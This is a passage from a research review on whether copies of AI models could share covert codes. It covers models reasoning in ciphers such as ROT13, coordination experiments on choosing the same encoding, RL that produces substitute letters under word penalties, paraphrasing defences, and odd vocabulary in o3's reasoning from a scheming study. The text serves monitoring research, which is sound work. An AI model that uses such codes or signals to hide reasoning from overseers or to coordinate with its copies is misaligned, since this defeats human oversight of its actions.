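To reason in a cipher, a model has to write the cipher while thinking about something else. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tried to get four open models (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models) to reason in ROT13 about questions as simple as the capital of Hawaii. None of them produced legible ROT13, even when the prompt explained the letter substitutions. Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it, but the rest of the study required access to the model's weights, which its developer does not release.

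They therefore trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to reason in ROT13. They collected the model's responses to about 85,500 prompts, converted the reasoning to ROT13 and left the final answers in English. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the model reasoned in ROT13 and still answered in English. They then tested it on 50 questions, such as the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer that question, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. It named the right person in its encoded reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

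Fang and Marks then tested whether someone who did not know the code could recover the reasoning from the model's internal activity. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and they used the logit lens, which shows the word the model would be closest to writing if it stopped at a given layer. In the middle and later layers, that word was often the plain English one, although the model went on to write it in ROT13. The match with plain English was best at around layer 58.

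To rebuild whole passages, the researchers collected the lens's top word at each step, removed repeats and had a small language model turn the list into readable paragraphs. A larger model then graded each version against the true reasoning. Versions from layer 58 scored far higher than versions from layer 40, and the best ones used only the lens's highest-confidence words. The rebuilt passages were clear enough to follow but only approximated the original reasoning.

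ROT13 is easy to decode without a logit lens, but the experiment matters because its method never used the ROT13 table. If a model still represents a message in English while writing something else, a developer may be able to read the message without breaking the code, which would weaken even a cipher with a secret key.

It is too early to rely on this method. Fang and Marks point out that they trained the model lightly, on direct translations of its own English reasoning, which may have led it to keep reasoning in English. A code that emerged from reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word for word, and the lens might then show nothing useful. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so an outside auditor may be unable to use it.

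### Whether models can control how they reason

A model that can reason in a cipher may still be unable to do so on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 reasoning models followed instructions about the style of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word, between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Longer reasoning and RL both made control worse. In one small open model, compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during RL.

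OpenAI took this as good news for monitoring, which was reasonable at the time. But the score then rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Forkast's description of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also says that Astra is less monitorable than Sol.

The early scores may have understated what models could do. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that some open models scored near zero on style instructions, such as writing in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. This was partly because these models nearly always opened their reasoning with the same stock phrase, which already broke the instruction. Models that got past the opening could often keep to the required style. Another open model, GLM-5.2, followed half of the instructions without help.

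But a higher score does not necessarily mean a model is better at hiding things. Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models and found that models good at adding to their reasoning or changing its style were not generally good at leaving things out. The models that were better at style also tended to be easier to monitor. Leaving things out is the more worrying skill, and the UK institute found that recent models do it better than earlier ones when told to, although they struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

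Models' poor control over their reasoning was a real obstacle to using known ciphers in early 2026 and is a smaller one now. ROT13 would still be a poor way to hide reasoning, since anyone who looks at a page of it can see that it is encoded. A model also has less need for a cipher to hide its reasoning if it can do more of the work without writing anything.

### Which known ciphers could become a convention

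Base64 and ROT13 are the most realistic candidates for a shared code learned from training text. Each has a name and a single standard form, and both appear many times in pretraining data. The evidence on accuracy is stronger for ROT13, but base64 is easier to recognize. Neither encoding hides the presence of a message.

Of the well-known options, only a first-letter acrostic could pass as ordinary text. It also has an obvious standard form, but it holds little information and gives the receiver no cue to look for it. A copy might choose Caesar's shift of 3, but ROT13 is a better-known letter shift.

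Models know Atbash, the other letter shifts, the rarer kinds of Pig Latin and acrostics on second letters, and the *GardenBench* scores suggest that a strong model can decode most of them when told the rule. But two copies that have never communicated have nobody to tell them the rule, so high scores on these ciphers are poor evidence that copies could conspire in them. The scores are better evidence that a capable monitor could read a message once it had found the rule.

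## Coordination experiments: whether copies choose the same code

Two copies that can each use a hundred codes must still pick the same one to communicate. Researchers have measured how often copies agree, first in simple quizzes and later in games where one copy must signal to another.

### Matching answers in a quiz

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models multiple-choice questions that economists had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Depending on the task, players picked an option, guessed their partner's pick, or tried to choose the same option as their partner. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

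When people tried to match on the Nottingham questions, they scored 2.18, where 1 is no better than chance. A group of three Llama models from Meta scored 2.50, and a pair of Qwen models scored 2.14. On a question with five options, these scores mean two players match about 44%, 50% and 43% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

When picking freely, people scored only 1.20, but the Llama models scored 2.21 and the Qwen models 1.99. Most of the models' agreement therefore came from their default choices, and asking them to coordinate added little. On a question about prizes, the models did slightly worse when asked to match (2.71) than when picking freely (2.80). People's scores on the same question rose from 1.46 to 4.33, because most of them realized that money was the obvious choice.

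Agreement that comes from habit doesn't require copies to think about each other, but it can break when their prompts differ. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Two copies that saw the list in different orders would not match this way. On a question about years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime. But when the prompt mentioned Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league.

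Most people chose 2000 on that question when they had to guess a partner's pick. What stands out to a model may therefore not stand out to a person. A mixed group of people and GPT-oss-120B scored 0.87 lower on the Nottingham questions than people alone. A human overseer might not think of a convention that is obvious to two copies.

### GPT-4 copies and encoding schemes

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested agreement on codes directly. They told one copy of GPT-4 that it would encode messages and another that it would decode them. Each copy knew that its partner was a clone and that they had to choose the same scheme independently. The researchers ran the test at two temperatures. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At 0 the model nearly always writes the most probable word.)

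| What the two copies had to match | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a simple scheme | 40% | 56% |
| The steps of a complex scheme | 20% | 16% |
| Python code to encode and decode | 40% | 22% |

The encoder and decoder had slightly different prompts, which may explain why the 40% for simple schemes is surprisingly low. At temperature 0, two copies with the same prompt should give the same answer almost every time. In one sample pair, the encoder's prompt mentioned "a cryptographic coordination scheme" and the decoder's mentioned "a straightforward cryptographic coordination scheme". The encoder chose a combination of AES and SHA-256, two modern cryptographic standards, and the decoder chose a Caesar cipher with a shift of three. The word "straightforward" may have been enough to cause the different choices.

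More randomness raised agreement on simple schemes and lowered it on the harder tasks. This effect could be real, since two copies with different favourites may still match if they sometimes choose something else. It could also be noise, so these rates are best read as rough.

The results also overstate how well the copies coordinate in one respect, because the easiest task asked only for the name of a scheme. Two copies that both answer "Caesar cipher" would still need to choose the same shift to read each other's messages.

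The test also lacks a baseline. If GPT-4 names the Caesar cipher half the time when asked for any code, a high match rate reflects that habit rather than an ability to coordinate. A researcher could check this by asking for a code without mentioning a partner, much as Aharon and colleagues asked players simply to pick. *Schelling Coordination in LLMs*, a literature review from an Apart Research fellowship, suggests this kind of baseline for a related test.

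The review also reports that GPT-4 matched almost every time on heads or tails, where random players match half the time. On whole numbers, models matched about half the time. The studies leave some details unclear, including the range of numbers, so it is hard to tell how far this result exceeds chance. With a hundred numbers to choose from, random players would match 1% of the time.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found a similar rate of 49% for whole numbers and considered it high enough for models to agree on encoding schemes. That conclusion seems premature, because picking a number is a single choice and a working code usually requires several.

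### Agreement on a scheme but not on its details

Rippin and colleagues examined those further choices in the most detailed study of this question so far. They tested several Anthropic models, from the small Haiku to the larger Opus. Each agent had to design a hidden-message system to use with a partner and return a plan specifying every parameter. They collected 100 plans from each model in each of eight settings.

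The eight settings came from varying three things. The hidden messages either had to be undetectable or only had to work. The agents either shared a secret key or had access to public keys, which let anyone encrypt a message that only its intended receiver can decrypt. The prompt either spelled out what both agents knew or only told each agent what it had access to.

One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the plans by scheme and parameters. Another judged whether each plan would work if a partner copied it exactly. The researchers checked the first outputs by hand and then calculated three scores, all based on the coordination index:

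- **Scheme agreement** is the chance that two plans use the same family of scheme, whatever their parameters.
- **Parameter agreement** is the chance that two plans give the same value for a parameter, among plans that give one, averaged over all the parameters.
- **Complete agreement** is the estimated chance that two plans would work and match on everything.

The agents often chose the same family of scheme and matched on individual parameters, but the rate of complete agreement was close to zero in most settings. It was exactly zero for every model when the messages had to be undetectable, usually because there was some parameter on which no two plans matched.

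Rippin and colleagues conclude that complete agreement without communication or tools is "non-negligible under reasonable circumstances". Their results support this only for schemes that did not have to be undetectable, and an overseer has the best chance of finding those schemes.

A score of zero for complete agreement is weaker evidence against coordination than a sample of 100 plans suggests. The score counts matches only between plans that would have worked, and far fewer plans worked when the messages had to be undetectable. If all 100 had worked, they would have made 4,950 pairs, and even a one in a thousand chance of two plans matching on some parameter would almost certainly have produced a match. But if only ten worked, and each chose among 20 equally likely values for a parameter, there would be about a 7% chance that no two of them matched, even though any two copies have a 5%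 chance of matching.

More capable models generally produced more workable plans and agreed more often on schemes and parameters. Haiku was an exception, with high agreement for its size. Rippin and colleagues suggest that it has learned fewer schemes and so has fewer to choose from.

Spelling out what both agents knew did not seem to help. Plans were somewhat more likely to work with the plainer prompt. Plans that relied on public keys were also somewhat more likely to work than those that didn't. In theory, common knowledge should make coordination easier, but these agents probably chose schemes more by habit than by reasoning about their partners.

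### How far the planning results apply to real copies

Several parts of the design made agreement easier than it would be in practice. Every agent was prompted for a hidden-message system, which implied a partner and a shared task. The agents also had keys, which copies that had never communicated would not have. All the plans in a setting came from the same prompt, whereas a real sender and receiver would have different prompts.

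The lack of tools probably lowered the rate of complete agreement, because an agent with web access might find the same published design as its partner and copy all of its parameters. Rippin and colleagues expect such tools to raise that rate significantly.

The scoring was also strict, since a real receiver could try several values for a parameter once it had the message. The copy that sorted the plans worked on ten at a time, so it may sometimes have labeled the same choice differently in different batches, which would make agreement look lower than it was.

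All the models came from one developer, and their training may have given them similar preferences. Rippin and colleagues expect the results to hold for other developers' models, but they did not test this. Newer models may agree more often, since agreement generally rose with ability.

As a defence, the researchers suggest giving agents descriptions of many similar schemes, so that no single one stands out. They call this effective but resource-intensive, because making agreement very unlikely would take an enormous number of descriptions.

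### Signals between copies that know the game

A plan shows what a copy intends to do, but not whether its partner would understand the message. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested this with a word game. The sender sees two words, such as "vessel" and "hotel", learns which is the target, and writes a description of each. A separate copy of the same model then reads both descriptions and guesses which word is the target. The two copies know the rules but have no chance to agree on a signal.

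Each word in a pair is the target once, and the copies score only if the receiver is right both times. Guessing therefore succeeds 25% of the time. The researchers tested seven models on 300 pairs of words.

Senders could signal however they liked in one version, but in the other they had to avoid signals that an ordinary reader would notice. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that had not been given the rules, acted as that reader, and any description it flagged counted as a failure.

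| Model | Any signal allowed | Obvious signals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 5% |

The high scores in the first column are weak evidence of shared codes, because many senders wrote something like "this is the target". But Gemini 3.1 Pro's 92% in the second column shows that two copies of at least one model can settle on a signal without arranging it, even when they have to avoid the obvious ones.

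Some of the low scores came from unfinished answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro often used up its limit of 2,500 tokens (pieces of words) reconsidering how to hide the signal before finishing its descriptions. Its copies might have understood each other if they had finished.

In one example from the study, the first letters in a description spelled "TARGET", although the two copies had not agreed to use an acrostic. GPT-4o mini checked only for explicit hints and allowed acrostics by design. Shirnin and Kudelya therefore describe the scores as a measure of what a casual reader would miss.

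The game is also easier than exchanging real messages. The receiver chooses between only two words, so the signal carries a single bit. More importantly, the receiver knows that there is a signal. Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination in several informal attempts where the receiver wasn't told about the signal. They advise caution because they did not test this systematically, but the result may be the most important one for AI monitoring, since a monitor wouldn't be told either.

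### Expectations that agents share before they interact

Two agents may also agree on what a message means because some meanings seem natural to both. *Despite Instructions* tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The researchers separately asked fresh senders and receivers to match four values with four messages. There are 24 ways to do this, and a receiver that guessed would be right about 25% of the time.

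When the messages described the weather, senders and receivers tended to use the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. A receiver with no experience of the sender identified every value correctly when the sender used this order, but got every value wrong when the sender used an order chosen to conflict with it. Feedback on whether each guess was correct fixed the mismatch by the eighth round.

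The favoured order for stages of the day gave receivers an early advantage, as the weather order did. Messages about compass directions or inspections gave them no clear advantage over a simple strategy of starting with no preferred order and ruling out possibilities while learning.

The compass results also raise a doubt about studies that rely on copies' stated plans. When the researchers asked senders and receivers separately how they would match the values, their answers agreed completely, but in actual play the receivers' accuracy started well below perfect. Copies that describe the same code when asked may therefore use it differently, and the receiver might not be able to read the message.

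The weather order shows that two agents may need to arrange little in advance. It also offers little secrecy, because most people would probably put clear skies at one end and thunderstorms at the other. With enough rounds of feedback, some pairs of agents also learned to pass confidential information in messages that a monitor had approved.

### Whether identical weights add anything to shared culture

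Two models from different companies have been trained on much of the same text. If both have learned base64 and the usual order of the weather, they may not need identical weights to decode each other's messages.

Aharon and colleagues found that models agreed substantially more often on simple choices within a family than in a mixed group of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models. The Llama group contained three different releases, so copies of a single release would probably agree even more. The experiment with wiki titles showed a similar pattern.

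The evidence is less clear for hidden signals. Shirnin and Kudelya paired three models with each other on 30 of their word pairs, again counting obvious signals as failures. The six combinations succeeded between 40% and 83% of the time, averaging 62%. Copies of the same model score 100% in this comparison, but only because the researchers chose word pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies.

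Another test on the same 30 pairs suggests that the true figure for copies may be well below 100%. The sender had to steer its copy towards the wrong word. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded every time, but Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded 40% of the time and gpt-oss-120b only 23%. The changed instructions may explain part of the drop. Even so, the gap between 62% and 100% doesn't fairly measure how much identical weights help.

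Two different models can fail to communicate because they have different habits, but also because one of them is a poor reader. Gemini 3.1 Pro understood 83% of gpt-oss-120b's signals, while Qwen 3.6 Plus understood 67%. In a separate experiment in *Despite Instructions*, GPT-5.6 Sol learned to read hidden values from the sentences that Claude Sonnet 5 chose, but Sonnet did no better than chance when the two swapped roles.

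Another group of researchers tested whether shared weights could replace a prior agreement. They gave a sender and a receiver the same list of numbers as a key, but left each to work out how to use it. OpenAI's o3-mini was good at writing messages under these conditions, but DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded them as successfully as another copy of o3-mini did, so identical weights gave no advantage.

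In a related test, o3-mini also had to hide its message in harmless text. It often ignored the key, so a reader without the key could decode the message just as well. The copy of o3-mini that received the message often found the right method by trying several until readable text appeared, and an overseer who suspected a message could do the same.

The result was different when the sender had to invent the key. The researchers asked each model to use the Latin name of a bird, which leaves thousands of choices, none of them obvious. A second copy of GPT-4.1 could decode about half of the messages that the first had encoded correctly, and other models were less successful. Training GPT-4.1 further to have a favourite bird made its messages unreadable to every other model in the test, but the developer could learn which bird it was by asking another copy.

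Identical weights therefore seem to help most when a choice is arbitrary and nothing in the training text settles it. They add little when one option is obvious or when a capable reader can work out the code from the message. A developer could make it harder for a model and its monitor to agree on a code by using another company's model as the monitor, since the two would share fewer arbitrary habits, though they would still share the best-known codes.

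## Training experiments: how reward can create a code

If a habit of wording happens to earn reward in reinforcement learning (RL), it can end up in the weights that all copies share. The copies could then have a code in common without having to choose one.

### How a lucky guess could become a code

An argument posted on an AI forum in 2023 starts from raters' preference for chatbot answers that were both short and correct. These goals often conflict on hard questions, because a model has to write out its steps to get the answer right. However, the model does as much computation for an easy word as for a hard one, so it has spare capacity while it writes a polite opening sentence.

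Suppose someone asks for 42 × 42 and the model is undecided between two answers. By chance, writing "a" in its opening makes the model slightly more likely to give the lower answer, and writing "an" makes it more likely to give the higher one. The model writes "a" and gives the lower answer, 1,764, which is correct. Training then makes the model more likely to write "a", and more likely to give the lower answer after it. Later, the use of commas might let the opening distinguish four answers instead of two. According to the argument, a bland opening could eventually carry about 25 bits.

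One lucky answer is not enough to start this. The model has to write "a" more often when the lower answer is right, so it must have partly worked out the answer by then. Suppose it writes "a" with probability ½ + *s* when the lower answer is right and ½ − *s* when the higher one is. After "a" it gives the lower answer with probability ½ + *r*, and after "an" with probability ½ − *r*. If each answer is right half the time, its chance of success is

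½ + 2*sr*.

If *s* and *r* are both 0.05, the model is right 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. When both are 0.3 it is right 68% of the time, and when both are 0.5 it is always right. If either is zero, raising the other doesn't improve accuracy. A code should therefore start slowly and then grow quickly. The result is the same if *s* and *r* are both negative, except that "a" then stands for the higher answer. A training run ends up with one version or the other by chance.

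Experiments support some steps of this argument better than others. In a coin-flip experiment described below, RL strengthened an arbitrary link between a letter and a meaning. Models can also use an opening sentence to carry an intermediate result, though the evidence comes from a model that researchers taught to do it. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to match its users' political views. A user's biography gave only a birth year and an opinion of the president elected when the user was a certain age, so the model had to work out the election year first. The researchers gave each of 18 election years its own opening sentence and fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples. It then matched users' views more often than a model that answered directly. Randomly chosen openings didn't help. Two of the six training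 runs did not learn to use the code accurately, even though the researchers had supplied it.

The step from a few distinctions to 25 bits has the least support. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, trained a small network, the speaker, to describe rules to a second network in eight invented symbols. With 239 families of rules to describe, a speaker trained on reward alone used only about 50 main messages, which can carry less than 6 bits. A 25-bit code needs more than 33 million messages. Doubling the length of the messages did not make the rules easier to tell apart.

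According to the 2023 argument, a code becomes locked in once later models train on text that contains it, but the code has to arise before those models can learn it.

### Penalties for certain words

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) studied a more direct pressure, process supervision, which rewards or penalizes a model's reasoning as well as its answer. A developer might use it to remove suspicious or unattractive language from the chain of thought. In these experiments, a model that nobody had told to invent a code gained reward for a correct answer and lost some when a simple text search found banned strings in its reasoning.

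In the easiest task, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, had to multiply numbers such as 234 and 789. When the researchers banned the asterisk, it wrote "times". When they banned seven strings, it used a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. When they banned about 70, it used a rare character that looks much like an asterisk. The model still multiplied as before, and any human reader could follow its working.

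In the coin-flip task, the model was given the starting side of a coin and told whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before. It had to keep track of the coin to get the final side right. The researchers banned "Heads" and "Tails", then "Head" and "Tail", and finally the letters H and T. In successful runs, the model wrote R for heads and L for tails. Other runs used S and D, or P and D.

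Skaf and colleagues then tested whether the model used these letters to solve the puzzles. They wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, giving the same letter for the first flip whatever the true result was. The model normally got 98% of 320 puzzles right, and still did when the researchers supplied only the words "Flip 1:". Accuracy fell to 56% when they added an R and to 55% when they added an L. A fixed letter would be wrong about half the time, so a model that relied on the supplied letter would score roughly this. This is strong evidence that the letters had replaced "heads" and "tails" in the same step-by-step method.

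### Substitutes for names the model had never seen

Skaf and colleagues tested whether a model would learn something more general than a list of substitutes, which is useful only for the words on it. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model stories about what different characters knew and believed. They penalized it for writing certain characters' names in its reasoning, then tested it on stories with names that had never appeared in training. They repeated the experiment ten times.

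The model soon used fewer names in both sets of stories, replacing them with nicknames, initials, Chinese characters or general nouns. Its scores on the questions stayed roughly the same. A rule such as "use initials" needs no codebook, so two copies could apply it to a name that neither had seen before.

This result is weaker than the coin-flip one. The model could already answer many of the questions before training, and the researchers tested only the coin-flip letters for their effect on the answer. Some of the reasoning was also clearly confused. In one example, the model wrote "Sharon" where the story had Samuel, then decided the question must contain a typo.

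The prompt could influence which code appeared. An early prompt asked for answers in lowercase, and the model began to write names in lowercase too, so the text search missed them. Skaf and colleagues removed the instruction from later prompts. This effect makes little difference for copies that train together, but models from two developers with different prompt templates might end up with different codes.

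### Why training often finds no code

Even in the coin-flip task, only one of the three final runs reached the maximum reward within six hours, although the researchers had tuned the training to encourage exploration. The model learned faster when they told it to say "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, or when they added ready-made successful examples to its training, which suggests that finding a code was much harder for it than using one.

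*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an earlier account of this work, reports that such a simple code was surprisingly hard to learn through RL. In its other tasks, models evaded the text search by using synonyms and misspellings. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports a similar failure. The model sometimes fooled a weak monitor, but with a stronger one, RL never produced reasoning that was both illegible and useful, even after about 4,000 steps and a billion words or word pieces of output.

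Experiments with simpler agents suggest why. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained pairs of simulated robots in which one could see a target and the other could not. In a task with two robot arms, pairs whose sender had to learn its signals from scratch succeeded 56% of the time, not significantly more than the 49% that pairs achieved without signals. When Chauhan and Bera started with a receiver that already responded to a sensible set of signals, success rose to 86%. These pairs also had more training and inherited better motor skills, so the receiver may not explain the whole improvement. But the improvement is what the formula above predicts, because *r* is large when the receiver is competent, and the sender then gains from even a small increase in *s*.

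Reward can also lead to a useless code. In Capone's experiments, when the speaker was given easy and hard rules together from the start, it drifted towards sending the same message for everything. The receiver then learned to ignore the message, so nothing rewarded the speaker for varying it. The pair solved 2.3% of new problems, compared with 15.0% when Capone added a reward for informative messages. In a small pilot with two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, the same thing happened in all eight runs without that extra reward.

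These failures suggest that an arbitrary code is less likely to appear by accident in any one run. They are weaker evidence against one appearing in training on a much larger scale, where a rare coincidence has more chances to occur.

### Sending a message and reasoning in code

*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* used RL to train models to develop covert encodings and to use them when prompted. It also tested them in realistic situations where a model might have an incentive to hide its reasoning but was not asked to. The models' abilities were "rudimentary" in both security and capacity. They hid much more information when told which algorithm to use, so RL alone had not produced a strong code.

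*Emergence of Steganography Between Large Language Models* reports more success with a narrower task. One model summarized job applicants' cover letters and another decided whom to select. The summarizer also had sensitive information that had correlated with good candidates in the past, which it was not allowed to pass on. Nobody prompted the models to hide anything, but hidden signals emerged because they earned reward.

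The experiments used two kinds of training. Gradient-based RL changes a model's weights, so every copy of the trained model shares any code learned this way. In-context RL puts feedback in the model's prompt without changing its weights, so a copy without that feedback would be unlikely to use the code.

In the screening experiment, one model passed a known fact to another. Working through a problem in hidden text, which the experiment did not show, is much harder. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared the two skills directly. With RL, models readily learned to hide a message they had been given, and to reason in text that was unreadable but obviously a code. They mostly failed to learn to reason inside text that seemed to be about something else. Schulz and colleagues suspect that a model struggles to read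 the last hidden step, work out the next one and write a sensible cover text all at once.

RL did teach hidden reasoning on one task, where the ordinary answer included many arbitrary choices. One large model learned it when training rewarded only the final result. But the researchers had supplied the code, so this too shows a model adopting a code rather than inventing one. For copies that only need to exchange a signal, the easier skill may be enough.

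### Paraphrasing as a test for hidden information

If a model hides information in its choice of words, changing the words should destroy it. Roger and Greenblatt tested this by writing programs that hid messages in text, then asking a model to paraphrase the result. They used programs to test the defence against better codes than models could yet invent. Under the right conditions, no more than about 3 bits survived in each kilobyte of text (about 170 words). At that rate, a 2,000-word report might still carry 36 bits, enough for a seven-letter word.

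The paraphraser also must not understand the code, or it might preserve the message. This is a reason not to paraphrase with a copy of the model that wrote the text.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes a test of an early version of Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers took 10,000 examples of its correct maths reasoning and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then trained one version of the underlying model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried hidden steps, the second version should have done worse, but the two were almost equally accurate.

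One of the researchers put a rough limit on what the test could have missed. If paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any hidden links, then hidden reasoning added at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with more than 50 for writing out reasoning.

Commenters on the post pointed out that a model trained on paraphrases might learn a paraphrased form of the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might also recognize a related model's code and keep it, although the researcher thought this very unlikely. A code that depends on ideas rather than wording would also survive paraphrasing. More fundamentally, the model had plenty of room to write out its maths and perhaps no reason to hide any of it. The result is good evidence that ordinary RL on maths had not produced much hidden reasoning in that model, but weaker evidence about training that penalizes long reasoning or certain words.

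The test does seem able to detect a code. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models (2026)* applied a paraphrasing measure to a model that researchers had deliberately trained to reason in a code, and the measure consistently flagged the model under every version of paraphrasing tested.

### Whether a readable substitute counts as steganography

One critic of this research argues that the coin-flip letters are ciphered reasoning rather than steganography. Anyone can see the R and the L, so the model has replaced some words but has not hidden that it is reasoning about something. The critic suggests that an overseer could interrupt the model mid-reasoning and ask what the letters mean. Another commenter points out that S and D may just be short for "same" and "different", which fit the puzzle.

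The objection is right about what an ordinary reader can notice. Skaf and colleagues use a looser definition, calling reasoning steganographic if a particular monitor fails to detect it and the model needs it to solve the task. Their monitor searched the text for banned strings, which is about as weak as a monitor can be. Schulz and colleagues also describe the resulting reasoning as legible.

But the letters R and L, like base64, can be shared without being hidden. Two copies of the trained model could both use R for heads, and an overseer could still work out its meaning from one puzzle with a known answer. So the experiment is better evidence that training can give copies a common code than that the code would get past a careful reader.

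### Copies of the trained model

The test with inserted letters also helps show that copies would understand each other. The researchers wrote the R or L themselves, and the model treated it as its own. A second copy that received the same letter in the same place would have the same weights and the same text, so it should react the same way, even if the two copies had never interacted.

But a real receiver would usually have a different prompt, and a model that reads R as heads while solving coin puzzles may not do so while reviewing computer code. Knowing that R means heads also wouldn't help a monitor unless the agent had something to say about coins. The names experiment is more worrying because the habit carried over to names the model had never seen, although the stories were still of the same kind.

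A reader from outside the training run can sometimes learn the code. Capone froze the speaker and trained a new receiver on its messages. The new receiver solved 11% to 12% of new problems, compared with 15.8% for the original receiver and 0.4% when the messages were shuffled. An overseer with enough examples of messages and their effects might learn to read a code the same way.

### Partners from different training runs

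Separately trained agents often fail to understand each other, even when they are trained the same way. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other limited hints about the cards' colours and numbers and try to play the cards in the right order. The maximum score is 25.

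The researchers trained 12 agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. They used four slightly different network designs, with three training runs of each. Agents scored 23.97 on average when partnered with their own copies, but 2.52 when partnered with agents from other runs.

The agents had given the hints private meanings. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but when it was paired with an agent from another run, that agent took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. Nothing in the rules makes either meaning better, so each run arrived at its own by chance, just as *s* and *r* can both be positive in one run and both negative in another. If a sender from one of those runs is paired with a receiver from the other, the formula gives a success rate below one half, or zero if both habits are fully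 formed.

Other-play shuffles the colours differently for each partner during training, so that an agent can't rely on the fifth colour having a special meaning. This raised the score with partners from other runs to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether a card was playable raised it to 17.65 on its own, and the two methods together raised it to 22.07.

The fall to 2.52 overstates the effect of chance alone, because many of the partners also had different network designs. Another self-play agent, which the researchers picked because it worked well with others, scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in their random starting point.

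Chauhan and Bera found a similar failure in a task where a flying robot sees which of four areas contains a goal and sends one of four symbols to a vehicle on the ground. Across 25 training runs, robots that had trained together succeeded 98.0% of the time. Misread messages reduced success to 14.4% for partners from different runs, below the 24.2% that a scripted vehicle achieved with no messages.

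The best table the researchers could build for translating symbols between runs left at least 77% of the gap, so the runs differed in more than how they assigned the four symbols. One likely reason the table fell short is that the symbols mixed the location of the goal with steering directions, so a symbol in one run had no exact equivalent in another.

### When separate runs agree

Those robots and card players started with random weights and knew no language. Two training runs that start from the same language model begin with the same associations, so they may well settle on the same code more often. They don't always match, since the coin-flip runs produced three different pairs of letters, although D appeared in two of them.

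The results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) contrast sharply with the Hanabi result. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play cooperative games. Each session started afresh, had no access to the others' work, and tested its program only against copies of that program. In one version of Yokai, a card game, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 7.5 with their own partners and 1.6 with partners from other runs. Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 with copies of themselves and 7.3 with programs from other sessions. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together.

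The sessions' success shows that agents can develop their strategies separately and still agree, if they start with enough common knowledge and aim for something a stranger would understand. The sessions had an advantage because their instructions told them to prepare for unfamiliar partners. They also wrote programs and did not go through RL, so their success doesn't show that two RL runs would invent the same code.

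The substitutes in the multiplication task fit this pattern. A model from another run could probably understand "times" or a character that looks like an asterisk, but so could an overseer. A model from another run would have more trouble with an arbitrary R and L.

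## Observations of working models: odd vocabulary, shorthand and agents' talk of private languages

The codes in those experiments came from narrow tasks that researchers set up to produce them. Developers have also found strange wording in large models trained for ordinary work. The odd words would count as a shared code only if they carried a meaning that a second copy could recover.

### Strange words in o3's reasoning

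OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes filled its chain of thought with words with no obvious connection to the task. One passage includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and others repeat words such as "disclaim" ten times or more. These examples come from an OpenAI and Apollo Research study of scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

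*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes some of that study's word counts. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary human text, and 6,943 times as common in tests of whether the model would misbehave. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in web text. These ratios are hard to interpret without knowing how rare each word normally is. If "marinade" makes up one word in a million of ordinary text, o3 used it about once every 120 words on the science puzzles, but if it makes up one in ten million, the rate was about once every 1,200.

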